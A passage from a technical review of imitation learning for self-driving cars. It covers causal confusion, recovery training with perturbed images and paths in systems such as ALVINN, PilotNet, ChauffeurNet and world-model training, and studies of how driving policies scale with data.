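| Residual action prediction | Replaces the action with its change as the target for memory | 52.0 |

The adversarial method did slightly worse than plain cloning, which fits the weak image results its inventors reported. History clearly helped here, since the single-image policy did worst. Residual prediction kept most of that benefit, but nearly half of its drives still failed.

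Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving, and replaced all the earlier images with the current one. The scene ahead was the same, but the car now seemed to be standing still. Plain cloning switched to stopping in 41 percent of cases, and residual prediction in 16 percent.

A different approach selects the causes before training the part of the system that controls speed. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) compressed an overhead view of the scene into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. They report over 75 percent fewer inertia failures and over 30 percent fewer collisions than earlier methods in CARLA. Both reductions matter because a policy that simply accelerates more readily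 would get stuck less often but crash more.

Samsami and colleagues' selection test, Granger causality, still relies on prediction. They note that it finds true causes only if the variables include everything that may influence speed. The dashboard light would probably pass the test, since a car slows down just after the light comes on, so the method doesn't protect against this kind of false cue when the input contains one.

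### Whether this is covariate shift under another name

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that the causal diagnosis is mistaken. Confounding is a problem when a hidden factor influences both the observation and the action. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe all the relevant variables, so p(a | do(x)) equals p(a | x). Plain cloning would therefore find the right policy given unlimited data that covered every combination of circumstances. On this view, cloning fails because data are limited or the network can't represent the expert's behavior. The network then relies on a feature that predicts well in the recordings but not once the policy's own mistakes affect it.

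The paper supports this with tests on seven standard control tasks, where plain cloning from 25 demonstrations mostly came close to the expert. On a walking robot, cloning scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The researchers also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some by de Haan and colleagues. With better optimization and different networks, they got reasonable results. This weakens the experimental case for causal confusion on simple tasks, but it doesn't show that cloning is safe for driving. The paper calls the standard tasks too easy to reproduce the failures seen in real applications.

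It also concedes that a truly hidden cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. Driving has plenty of hidden causes, such as a siren that the cameras don't record. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate causes that only the expert could observe from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner observed. They treat causal confusion and the setting of *Feedback in Imitation Learning* as special cases of this wider problem. Their remedy uses older parts of the history to filter out the disturbances, but they tested it on a ticket-pricing problem and simulated robots, not on cars.

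The objection is right about the dashboard light if the recordings include enough moments when the light is on and there is no reason to brake, but such moments are rare in ordinary driving. The CARLA recordings also show why a general remedy for covariate shift may miss the problem. They included deliberate steering disturbances so that the policy could learn to return to its lane, yet the cars still got stuck. The disturbances produced examples of a car that had drifted sideways, but not of a car standing still for no reason.

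The two explanations are compatible, because a false cue can cause the first mistake and feedback then keeps it going. But they suggest different repairs, either recording the missing situations or making the cue less useful. In the dense-traffic comparison, residual prediction beat DAgger even though DAgger had 150,000 extra expert labels, but one benchmark isn't enough to show which repair is better in general.

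These driving experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and the CARLA policies mostly chose immediate steering and acceleration. Planners that predict several seconds of movement can't succeed by repeating a single pedal position, but they can continue the car's recent motion, as the network without cameras did on nuScenes. It is unclear how much today's larger planners depend on that shortcut. Developers can check without putting a car on the road by using the image-replacement test, in which they keep the scene ahead fixed, alter the apparent past motion, and see whether the plan changes from going to stopping.

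## Teaching recovery with shifted images and perturbed paths

Perturbation supplies the examples of recovery that ordinary recordings lack, with less effort than DAgger. Developers alter a recording of good driving so that the car appears to be off course, then calculate the steering or the path that would bring it back. The ALVINN project did this with single camera images around 1990. Later systems altered the car's path on a map, and then simulated whole drives in which the policy had to deal with its own mistakes.

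### ALVINN and the live driver

In 1988, Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN network on 1,200 artificial road images. The program that drew them placed the road at many positions and angles, so the data included off-course views. But drawing the images took about six hours of computer time, and networks trained on them often drove poorly because the images differed from real roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that became confused at a sharp bend because its artificial roads had curved less. Multi-lane and off-road scenes would have needed a far more complex drawing program.

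*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the replacement, which Pomerleau calls training on the fly. While a person drives the van, the network learns to predict the person's current steering direction from the latest camera image. The network was tiny, with fewer than 5,000 connections. It had 960 inputs (one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 image), 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

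Live driving brought two problems that the artificial images had avoided. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to recover. And on a long straight stretch, the network received so many similar images that it would forget how to drive on bends. The training procedure dealt with both:

1. Reduce the current camera image to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. Make 14 altered copies, in which the van appears up to 1.25 metres to either side and up to 6 degrees off its heading. Give each copy a corrected steering direction.
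3. Put the 15 new examples into a buffer of 200, in place of 15 old ones.
4. Adjust the network's weights once, using all 200 examples, and start again with a new image.

The network needed about 50 rounds of training, which took around five minutes on the van's computer while the person drove at about 4 miles per hour. It therefore learned a road from roughly 50 camera images, which the alterations turned into 750 examples. It could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road that were not in the training images.

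The choice of which examples to discard also mattered. In one version, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so straight-road images replaced each other and the rare images of bends stayed in the buffer. The version in *Efficient Training* discarded the ten examples that the network already predicted best, plus five at random. The random discards kept the buffer from filling with the driver's momentary steering mistakes, which the network could never learn to predict.

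### From a shifted image to a steering target

To show the road from a position further right, the software moves the scene left. Pixels near the bottom of the image, which show nearby ground, move a long way, while those near the horizon hardly move.

The steering target needs correcting too. Pomerleau's rule is to steer toward the point the person was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose this distance is seven metres, as in the 1988 network, and the person was driving straight along the middle of the road. If the altered image shows the road from one metre further right, the point is seven metres ahead of the van and one metre to its left.

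A van with its steering held still follows a circle. The circle that starts in the direction the van is pointing and passes through a point x metres ahead and y metres to the left has the radius

r = (x² + y²) / (2y)

Here r is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25 metres. The image from the middle of the road had the label "straight ahead", and the shifted copy gets the label "left, on a 25-metre radius". Rotations work the same way:

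| Where the van appears to be | Position of the target point | Steering label |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle, pointing along the road | 7.0 m ahead | Straight |
| 1 m to the right, pointing along the road | 7.0 m ahead, 1.0 m left | Left, 25 m radius |
| In the middle, pointing 6° to the right | 7.0 m ahead, 0.7 m left | Left, 33 m radius |
| 1 m to the right, pointing 6° to the right | 6.9 m ahead, 1.7 m left | Left, 14 m radius |

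A van that followed the 25-metre curve all the way to the target point would arrive pointing 16 degrees to the left of the road. But the network processed 25 images per second, and the target point moved further along the road with each new image, so the curve flattened as the van approached the middle.

This geometry holds for the road surface, because the camera's height and angle above the ground are known, but not for anything that stands above it. The altered copies also can't show a van going too fast or another driver reacting to it.

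Shifted and rotated images also can't remove a false cue from the scene. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side. It drove well with the ditch on that side, but on the way back it swerved from side to side because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. Every shifted and rotated copy had kept the ditch on the right, so the copies taught recovery but didn't discourage the network from relying on the ditch.

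### Side cameras

NVIDIA's PilotNet revived the method with far more data. Its forerunner was DAVE, the 50-centimetre off-road truck in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. DAVE steered with a six-layer network and averaged only about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted a version that could drive on public roads.

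The recording car had three cameras behind its windshield. The left camera recorded almost what the center camera would have recorded if the car had been further left, so it supplied a real off-center image that needed no warping. The right camera did the same for the other side. For all other shifts, and for every rotation, software warped the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

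The researchers chose the size of each shift or rotation at random, with a spread twice as wide as they had measured in human driving. The corrected label was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 40 metres in that time, so the correction is much gentler than ALVINN's. The network, which had about 250,000 weights, learned to predict 1/r instead of the turning radius r, because r is infinite when the car goes straight.

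By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten images per second, and included extra examples of bends.

The choice of perturbation matters. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which covers the project's first five years, describes an early test on a small wheeled robot whose network had learned only from shifted images. The robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres. The team suspected that it could recover from being too far to one side but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

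### What 98 percent autonomy meant

The researchers tested PilotNet in a simulator built from the same image warping. The network's steering moved a virtual car, and the software warped the next recorded image to show the road from the car's new position. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane center, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The researchers assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, which gives the score

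autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds, or one a minute, give 90 percent.

On the road, they measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98 percent on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey. If each takeover lasted six seconds, that means about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles on a divided highway without intervention. These are good results for 72 hours of data, but they cover only lane keeping. In the early road tests, the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed instead of PilotNet.

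### Networks that read the warping

In 2016 the researchers thought that the distortions from image warping were not a major problem for training. By 2019 they had found that they were, because PilotNet's simulator scores kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable.

The first clue came from recordings, included by accident, in which the human driver changed lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed these lane changes perfectly in simulation, because they had learned to steer by the distortions in the shifted images. The software assumes flat ground when it shifts the viewpoint, which makes a utility pole lean, and larger shifts make it lean more. In training, an undistorted image always meant that the car was on the recorded path, while a distorted one showed how far off the path it was and on which side. A network could therefore steer correctly by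 making the distortion disappear. This worked very well in the simulator, where the test images had the same distortions, but images from a real road had none.

Bojarski and colleagues designed a test for this. A person drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network then drove in simulations made from each recording. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in both simulations, while one that relies on distortions will drift toward wherever the human drove. If the human drove one metre to the left and then one metre to the right, and the network ended up half a metre to each side, its score is 50 percent. A network that copied the human's position exactly would score 100 percent.

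Networks trained to return to the human's path often scored above 50 percent. The team brought this below 5 percent by changing the target to the center of the lane, which human labelers marked on the recordings. Drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres from the center, so the car was no longer always on target in undistorted images. Distortion therefore became an unreliable cue, and the networks trained this way drove very well on real roads.

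The repair required people to mark lane centers, whereas in a recorded drive the driver's own path serves as the label. It also meant that the network was no longer copying that path. By 2020, after this and many other changes, PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, compared with about 10 for early versions. The figure excludes places where highways split or merge.

### Perturbing a path instead of an image

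Waymo's ChauffeurNet avoids warped images by not using camera images at all. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, relied on a separate perception system to find cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. Software then drew these on a map seen from above, in which each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground. The planning network received a stack of such drawings, 80 metres on a side:

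- the lanes, stop signs and curbs, with the speed limits and the intended route;
- the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other road users over the past second;
- the car's own outline and its path over the past eight seconds.

The network used these inputs to predict ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller turned them into steering and acceleration. The developers could place the car somewhere else just by redrawing the map around it, without making poles appear to lean.

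The abstract gives the size of the training set as 30 million examples, but the data section gives about 26 million, which at 0.2 seconds each matches the stated 60 days of continuous driving. Plain cloning on this data could follow lanes and stop at red lights. But it got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to pass, and it couldn't recover when it started out of position on a curve. It failed because expert drivers don't produce examples of these situations, not because it had too little data. Waymo says in *Learning to Drive*, a post about the research, that it doesn't want its drivers to climb curbs or nearly crash just to show a network how to recover.

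Bansal and colleagues created such examples by bending recorded paths:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end where they are.
2. Move the car's current position, near the middle of the stretch, by up to half a metre forward or back and up to half a metre sideways. Turn its heading by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the moved point and the end.
4. Discard the path if it curves too sharply to be practical.
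5. Train the network to drive the second half of the new path, which leads back to the original one.

Each perturbed example counted a tenth as much as a real one. Otherwise the network might have learned to swerve, because the first half of each altered path shows a car leaving its lane.

Some of these paths run into a parked car or over a curb. The researchers kept them on purpose, because their training objective contained more than imitation. The network also predicts which pixels the car will cover at each future moment. The collision loss adds up the predicted probabilities at every pixel that another road user occupies:

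L_collision = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, Obj is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, and WH is the number of pixels. If the network is certain that its car will cover 50 pixels of a parked car, those pixels add 50 to the sum, and training pushes the prediction away from them. The on-road loss does the same for pixels outside the road. A third loss penalizes any part of the predicted outline that falls outside a car-wide strip along the target path, whatever the car's speed. The paper also mentions encouraging progress, but none of its formulas rewards distance covered.

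The collision loss would do little with ordinary recordings alone. Once the network has learned to predict roughly what the driver did, its predictions no longer collide with anything, so the loss is close to zero. The perturbed paths keep the loss useful by introducing collisions.

### Dropping the past, and dropping the driver

ChauffeurNet's input includes the car's past path, so the model can learn the copycat shortcut, such as stopping at a stop sign only if the car has already been slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the past path from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position.

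They tested the finished system by removing things the car should react to. The car behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenes with a stop sign and in the same 20 without it, and again in a test with and without other vehicles. But every version they compared had used this dropout of past motion, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed.

A separate technique, imitation dropout, switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples. If a perturbed path leads through a parked car, the imitation loss pulls the prediction along that path while the collision loss pushes it away. Switching off the imitation losses resolves this conflict in favor of avoiding the car.

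The researchers added these ingredients one at a time and tested each version in 20 variations of each scenario:

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with past-motion dropout | Collides in about half, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| Adds perturbed paths | Collides in about half | Recovers at the lower speeds, half of the cases |
| Adds collision, on-road and other losses | Collides in about half | Recovers at the lower speeds, half of the cases |
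| Halves the weight of imitation | Collides in about half | Always recovers |
| Uses imitation dropout instead | Collides in 10 percent | Always recovers |

Perturbed paths taught the car to return to its lane, but they didn't help it avoid a parked car until the researchers combined them with imitation dropout. Halving the weight of the imitation loss reduces its average influence by the same amount as dropout, but was much less effective for avoiding the parked car, probably because the half-weighted loss still pushes the car toward the collision in every example.

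The versions ranked differently when driving behind a slow car. Some braked to a standstill and stayed there. The version with half-weighted imitation did better than the one with imitation dropout, which twice tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. Each scenario had only 20 variations, so two failures are 10 percent and small differences mean little, but no version was best at everything.

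The full system drove far better than the plain clone, although it predicted recorded driving less accurately across 10,000 test examples. It also drove a minivan on Waymo's private test track, where it handled curves, stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues describe it as not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Waymo said the planner in its cars at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning.

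Drawing the world from above removes camera artifacts, but any pedestrian the perception system missed is also absent from the perturbed examples. The other road users stay on their recorded paths when the car swerves toward them, so the network can't learn how a merging driver would respond. An engineer also has to decide which mistakes to simulate, and a half-metre displacement with a smooth return doesn't resemble standing still for no reason or braking a little too late at every intersection.

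### Letting the policy make its own mistakes

If the policy drives during training, developers don't have to guess which mistakes it will make. For *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) built a simulator for this that replays recorded traffic on a map. Suppose the log shows a cyclist ten metres ahead of the car and two metres to its right. If the policy has steered the car one metre further right than the human did, the simulator places the cyclist ten metres ahead and one metre to the right. The cyclist follows the recorded path whatever the car does.

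Training works like this:

1. Start from a recorded situation and let the policy drive for 32 steps.
2. Ignore the first 20 steps, because the car is still close to where the expert put it.
3. For the remaining 12, measure how far the car's position and heading are from the human driver's at the same moment.
4. Work backward through the simulated drive to find how each action affected the later distances, and adjust the policy accordingly.

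The last step is possible because every operation in the simulator is differentiable, so developers can use calculus to compute the effect that a small change in steering has several steps later. The human path is the target throughout, so no expert has to label anything.

The researchers trained several policies on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto and tested them on 3,600 stretches of 25 seconds each. The table gives failures per 1,000 simulated miles, averaged over three training runs. A policy counts as leaving the path if it strays more than two metres sideways from the human's route.

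| Training | Front and side collisions | Rear collisions | Leaving the path | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 474 | 997 | 1,618 | 3,091 |
| Perturbed paths, no past motion | 72 | 411 | 82 | 567 |
| Perturbed paths, past motion with dropout | 87 | 678 | 77 | 843 |
| Simulated driving, each step corrected separately | 73 | 125 | 141 | 341 |
| Simulated driving, corrections traced through time | 61 | 101 | 97 | 260 |

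Perturbation removed more than four fifths of plain cloning's failures. This is the clearest measurement of its value, although Scheel and colleagues used their own version of ChauffeurNet's method, without its additional losses. Adding the past path back as an input, even with dropout, made the result worse.

Training on simulated driving cut the total by another half, but nearly all of this gain comes from rear collisions. Without them, the two best methods are nearly equal, at about 154 failures for perturbed paths and 158 for simulated driving. Rear collisions are hard to interpret because a replayed car can't brake for the car in front. Some of them probably reflect hesitant driving, a real fault, and others would not have happened with a live driver behind. The experiment shows that a policy can learn recovery without hand-designed perturbations, but it gives weaker evidence that the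 resulting policy is safer.

The simulator is accurate only while the car stays close to the recorded path. The training objective helps by pulling the car back toward that path, but this also makes large errors rare in training. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) is named after the same simplification, in which the car responds to commands and everything else follows its recorded course. That method scores the possible actions in each replayed situation and trains a camera-based policy on the scores. Scheel and colleagues also tested their policy in a real car, on a private track with other traffic.

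### Generated roads

Replaying boxes on a map produces no camera images. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, wanted to let a policy that works from images alone practice in the same way. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* compares two ways of producing the images it needs.

One is a refined form of PilotNet's warping. Software estimates the distance to every pixel, instead of assuming flat ground, and redraws the scene from the new viewpoint. Trees and poles then stay upright if the estimates are right, but often the estimates are slightly off. The software also has to fill in whatever the original camera couldn't see. Headlights and reflections look wrong from the new angle, which is a serious limitation at night. The new viewpoint typically has to be within four metres of the original. The policy could also use the remaining artifacts to work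 out how far it was from the recorded path, as PilotNet had. To limit this, the researchers added noise to the image features during training, so that only about 700 bits of information could get through.

The other way is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from the preceding ones and the car's movement. The main version had 500 million weights and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving. A training drive runs as follows:

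1. Take two seconds of a recording as the starting point, and a one-second piece from several seconds later as the destination.
2. The policy sees the images so far and chooses how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate.
3. A model of the vehicle calculates where this takes the car, including effects such as delayed steering and wind.
4. The world model generates the image that the camera would record there.
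5. A planning part of the world model, which also sees the destination, predicts how a human-driven car would get there from its present position. This gives the action that the policy should have chosen.
6. The cycle repeats until the destination. The policy then learns to predict the recommended actions without seeing the destination.

The known destination makes recovery possible because every prediction has to lead back to where the human driver ended up. Without it, the planning part would predict that a car drifting toward the verge will keep drifting. The arrangement resembles DAgger, with a network as the teacher instead of a person.

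Goff and colleagues compared the policies in a conventional driving simulator that neither had trained in, and on held-out recordings:

| Test | Plain cloning | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in the lane from a small offset | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in predicting recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

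Plain cloning predicted the recorded driving most accurately but drove worst in the tests. The gap in driving is large enough to be convincing even with so few tests. The world model did no better than the simpler method of redrawing images, but the tests involved small sideways offsets, which redrawn images handle well. If the world model has an advantage, it should appear in situations that need larger movements, which the researchers left for later work.

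A group of 500 openpilot users then drove more than 40,000 trips with each policy over about two months. A conventional cruise-control system handled the speed. The system was on for 48 percent of the distance with the first policy and 52 percent with the second. These figures show that people found the steering usable, but they don't measure safety, and the test didn't include a policy trained by plain behavior cloning for comparison.

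Generated images have errors of their own. When the researchers commanded a half-metre swerve, the world model showed the car moving sideways by less than that, so the policy trains on mistakes that look smaller than they are. Because the destination is fixed, the model can also change the scene to produce a good outcome. In some of the published examples, a traffic light turns green in the generated video because the recording shows the car further down the road. A policy trained this way can learn to recover from an error, but its training will seldom include one that ends in a crash.

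World models face a similar limit because the recordings contain very little dangerous driving from which they could learn what a crash looks like. *ReSim* (2025) states that collecting varied hazardous driving in the real world is infeasible, and instead adds driving from a conventional simulator to the training data. Once a world model can generate bad outcomes, developers can penalize them directly, without needing a human path for the car to return to. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) cites several papers from 2026 that take this direction, including *DreamerAD*, which concerns reinforcement learning inside a learned world model.

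## What more fleet data improves, and what it does not

Fleets record real events that few engineers would think to simulate, such as the falling scooter and the flock of birds in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, while perturbation and simulation add mistakes that careful drivers don't make. A larger fleet also gives a policy more ordinary driving to copy, which reliably improves its predictions of what a human driver will do. The policy's own driving improves less reliably, and in several studies it stopped improving while prediction error was still falling.

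### From the car to the training set

A car with eight cameras records more video than a company can afford to upload, and most of it shows nothing unusual, so software in the car has to choose what to send. In a conference talk in June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said that his team had written 221 rules for this, called triggers. One fired when the radar and camera readings didn't match, and another when a detected object flickered in and out of view. Tesla also ran new networks in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where they made predictions without controlling the car, and used the triggers to find their mistakes. By Karpathy's account, several rounds of this produced a million ten-second clips. Tesla used the clips to train a network that locates other vehicles and estimates their speed, so the talk doesn't describe behavior cloning.

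The table breaks down the search for rare events that Xu and colleagues ran on Waymo's existing recordings:

| Stage | Miles left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Driving searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by automatic rules | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| Kept by human reviewers | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

The selection process kept only about one mile in 3,100. The automatic rules used labels that other software had already attached, such as the positions and predicted paths of nearby road users, rather than the video itself, and sorted events into eleven categories. A rule might select scenes with a cyclist losing control, a uniformed person directing traffic, or a road closure that forces a change of route. The team used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search the database for objects that no rule covered. People still had to decide whether an unusual scene was difficult. Waymo built this process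 for a public benchmark, and the figures don't show how much rare driving goes into its own training data.

Developers must also decide whose driving to copy. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses only manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers and excludes any miles that the car drove itself, even partly. The researchers sampled half-minute segments from nearly 6 million trips, then removed invalid and duplicate ones. The remaining 59.8 million segments came to about 500,000 hours, although a table in the report gives 447,000. Sliding a window along each segment in steps of 1.5 seconds gave about nine overlapping training examples per segment. A carmaker that records its customers, rather than professional drivers like Waymo's, has to filter out bad driving.

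A recording also shows how other road users behave. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the paths of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car's own driving. Ten miles of this data helped about as much as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. The same Waymo cars recorded both kinds of data in the same cities, so video from other sources might help less.

### What doubling the data buys

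Prediction error usually falls with more data according to a power law, which means that each doubling reduces the error by the same percentage. An early large study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), included researchers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained the same planner on sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest of which covers over 30,000 hours of real driving. The average displacement error followed

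error ∝ X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of demonstrations. Doubling X multiplies the error by 2^(−0.188), or about 0.88, which is a reduction of 12 percent.

Suppose a policy has an error of 1 metre after training on a million demonstrations. With two million the error falls to 0.88 metres, and with four million to 0.77. The first million extra demonstrations reduce the error by 12 centimetres, but the next two million reduce it by only 11. At this rate, halving the original error would take about 40 times as much data.

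More data can't bring a planner's error close to zero, because nobody can predict from the scene alone whether a driver will choose to change lanes. A pure power law would eventually fall close to zero, so *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant that sets a floor for the error. The NVIDIA researchers trained a camera-based planner on ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the researchers kept the training and test regions geographically separate so that the planner couldn't score well by memorizing streets.

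The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the error at the end of a three-second plan from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by less than 3 percent. From the fitted curve, Naumann and colleagues estimated what further gains would cost:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

The curve levels off only about 7 percent below the error at 8,192 hours, so by this estimate even unlimited data would add little. The estimate may still overstate the benefit of more data. When the researchers fitted the curve to the smaller datasets alone, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192.

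But the floor depends partly on the network. With an image-processing part about twice as large, the planner matched the old result using only about 3,000 hours of recordings. A developer who sees shrinking gains from new recordings may need a bigger model instead of a bigger fleet.

The averages also combine maneuvers that improved by different amounts. Almost 92 percent of the NVIDIA data was lane keeping, which improved most as the data grew. Lane changes, which made up 3 percent, improved more slowly. Adding two side cameras barely changed the overall error, but reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent.

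### When the driving stops improving

Naumann and colleagues then let their policies drive in a realistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with very little traffic. They measured how far a car got before it left the drivable area. This distance increased with more training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre, although the policies' predictions of human driving kept improving up to 8,192 hours. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

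Zheng and colleagues found less stark closed-loop results when they reconstructed 100 recorded scenes in a simulator and scored each drive for safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. With more data, efficiency and navigation rose steadily and rule-following rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They conclude that closed-loop performance doesn't follow a power law, though extra data may still have been helping. They also note that the simulated scenes did not fully match those in the open-loop test.

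*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer plateau with a much smaller model. The researchers cloned driving from up to 80,000 nine-second scenes, about 200 hours in total, from a public Waymo dataset. The policy received the positions of vehicles and roads instead of camera images, and the team left out scenes with traffic lights because the simulator couldn't handle them. The table shows results on new scenes, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows a network of similar size trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in the simulator with rewards for good outcomes.

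| Training | Scenes | Reaches its goal | Leaves the road | Hits a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 100 | 30.2% | 35.2% | 18.3% |
| Cloning | 1,000 | 54.3% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Cloning | 10,000 | 61.5% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Cloning | 20,000 | 70.9% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Cloning | 80,000 | 58.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 98.9% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

Jeon and colleagues place the plateau at about 20,000 scenes, though in their appendix they say most measures level off after 10,000. The share of cars reaching their goal varied widely between some of the training runs, so the peak at 20,000 may be chance. The collision figures are more informative. At 80,000 scenes, the cloned policy hit another vehicle in 7.6 percent of the scenes it had trained on and in 7.3 percent of new ones. Since it did no worse on new scenes, unfamiliarity doesn't explain the collisions, and adding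 more scenes of the same kind would do little to reduce them.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the network's internal signals where each nearby vehicle would be a few seconds later. With more data, the network got better at ignoring vehicles that were far away and would remain far away. But before a collision, information about the other vehicle became clear only in the final second, too late to avoid the crash.

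In another test, the policy left the road more often when all the other vehicles were removed, even though that should have made driving easier. It had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive, a form of causal confusion. This dependence weakened with more data but didn't disappear.

### Whether cloning, the simulator or the model is at fault

Performance in simulation could plateau for three reasons. The simulator might differ too much from the real roads in the recordings. The network might be too small to learn more. Or cloning might be the limit, because adding recordings of good driving adds few examples of recovering from mistakes.

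The simulator is a plausible explanation for the results of the NVIDIA study, where a policy that had learned from real camera images had to drive using computer-generated ones. It is a poor explanation for Jeon and colleagues' results, because their policy used no images and the reinforcement-learning policy drove well in the same simulator.

Jeon and colleagues kept their cloned network at 1.4 million parameters throughout, which may well have limited its performance. The reinforcement-learning network had only 1.2 million parameters and crashed much less often, so a network this small can learn to avoid more collisions. But it was trained in the simulator and didn't have to reproduce the varied habits of human drivers, which may require a larger network.

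The NVIDIA study makes the strongest case against plain cloning because its test was so easy. The cars mainly had to stay in their lane, yet they left the road after about a kilometre. PilotNet, which had recovery training, averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because PilotNet drove on real roads and a takeover isn't the same as leaving the drivable area, but a 500-fold gap is hard to explain without the recovery training. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift, and suggest generating paths that lead a car back to the lane centre.

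In terms of the earlier bounds, more ordinary driving lowers the error rate in the lane but does little for recovery.

#### What Waymo's results add

Waymo's own study is the main evidence against a general plateau. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The models predict the movements of eight road users at once, from the output of Waymo's perception system. The researchers varied compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, over more than two orders of magnitude. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data. They found that

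best model size ∝ C^0.63  and  best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models with the same training budget, and so needed far more data for their size. The researchers suggest that this is because driving data is mostly routine, and a model has to go through a lot of it to learn the less common maneuvers.

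Prediction error fell as a power law in compute, again toward a floor. To test driving, the researchers briefly retrained each model to plan for the Waymo car alone along a given route. In simulation, the planner worked like this:

1. Generate 128 possible trajectories.
2. Choose the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment that favors progress along the route.
3. Drive the first tenth of a second of it, then start again.

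Some of the surrounding road users replayed their recorded movements, and others were simulated and could react. The number of failed drives fell steadily as compute grew. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range is too small to establish a power law for driving, but they found no plateau like NVIDIA's.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between prediction and driving because they compared different designs, whereas Waymo scaled up a single simple one. This can't be the whole explanation, since the NVIDIA and Li Auto studies also scaled single designs. A more likely reason is that Waymo enlarged the model and the data together. Its planner also outputs movements as tokens, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect may reduce compounding errors by hiding small imprecisions.

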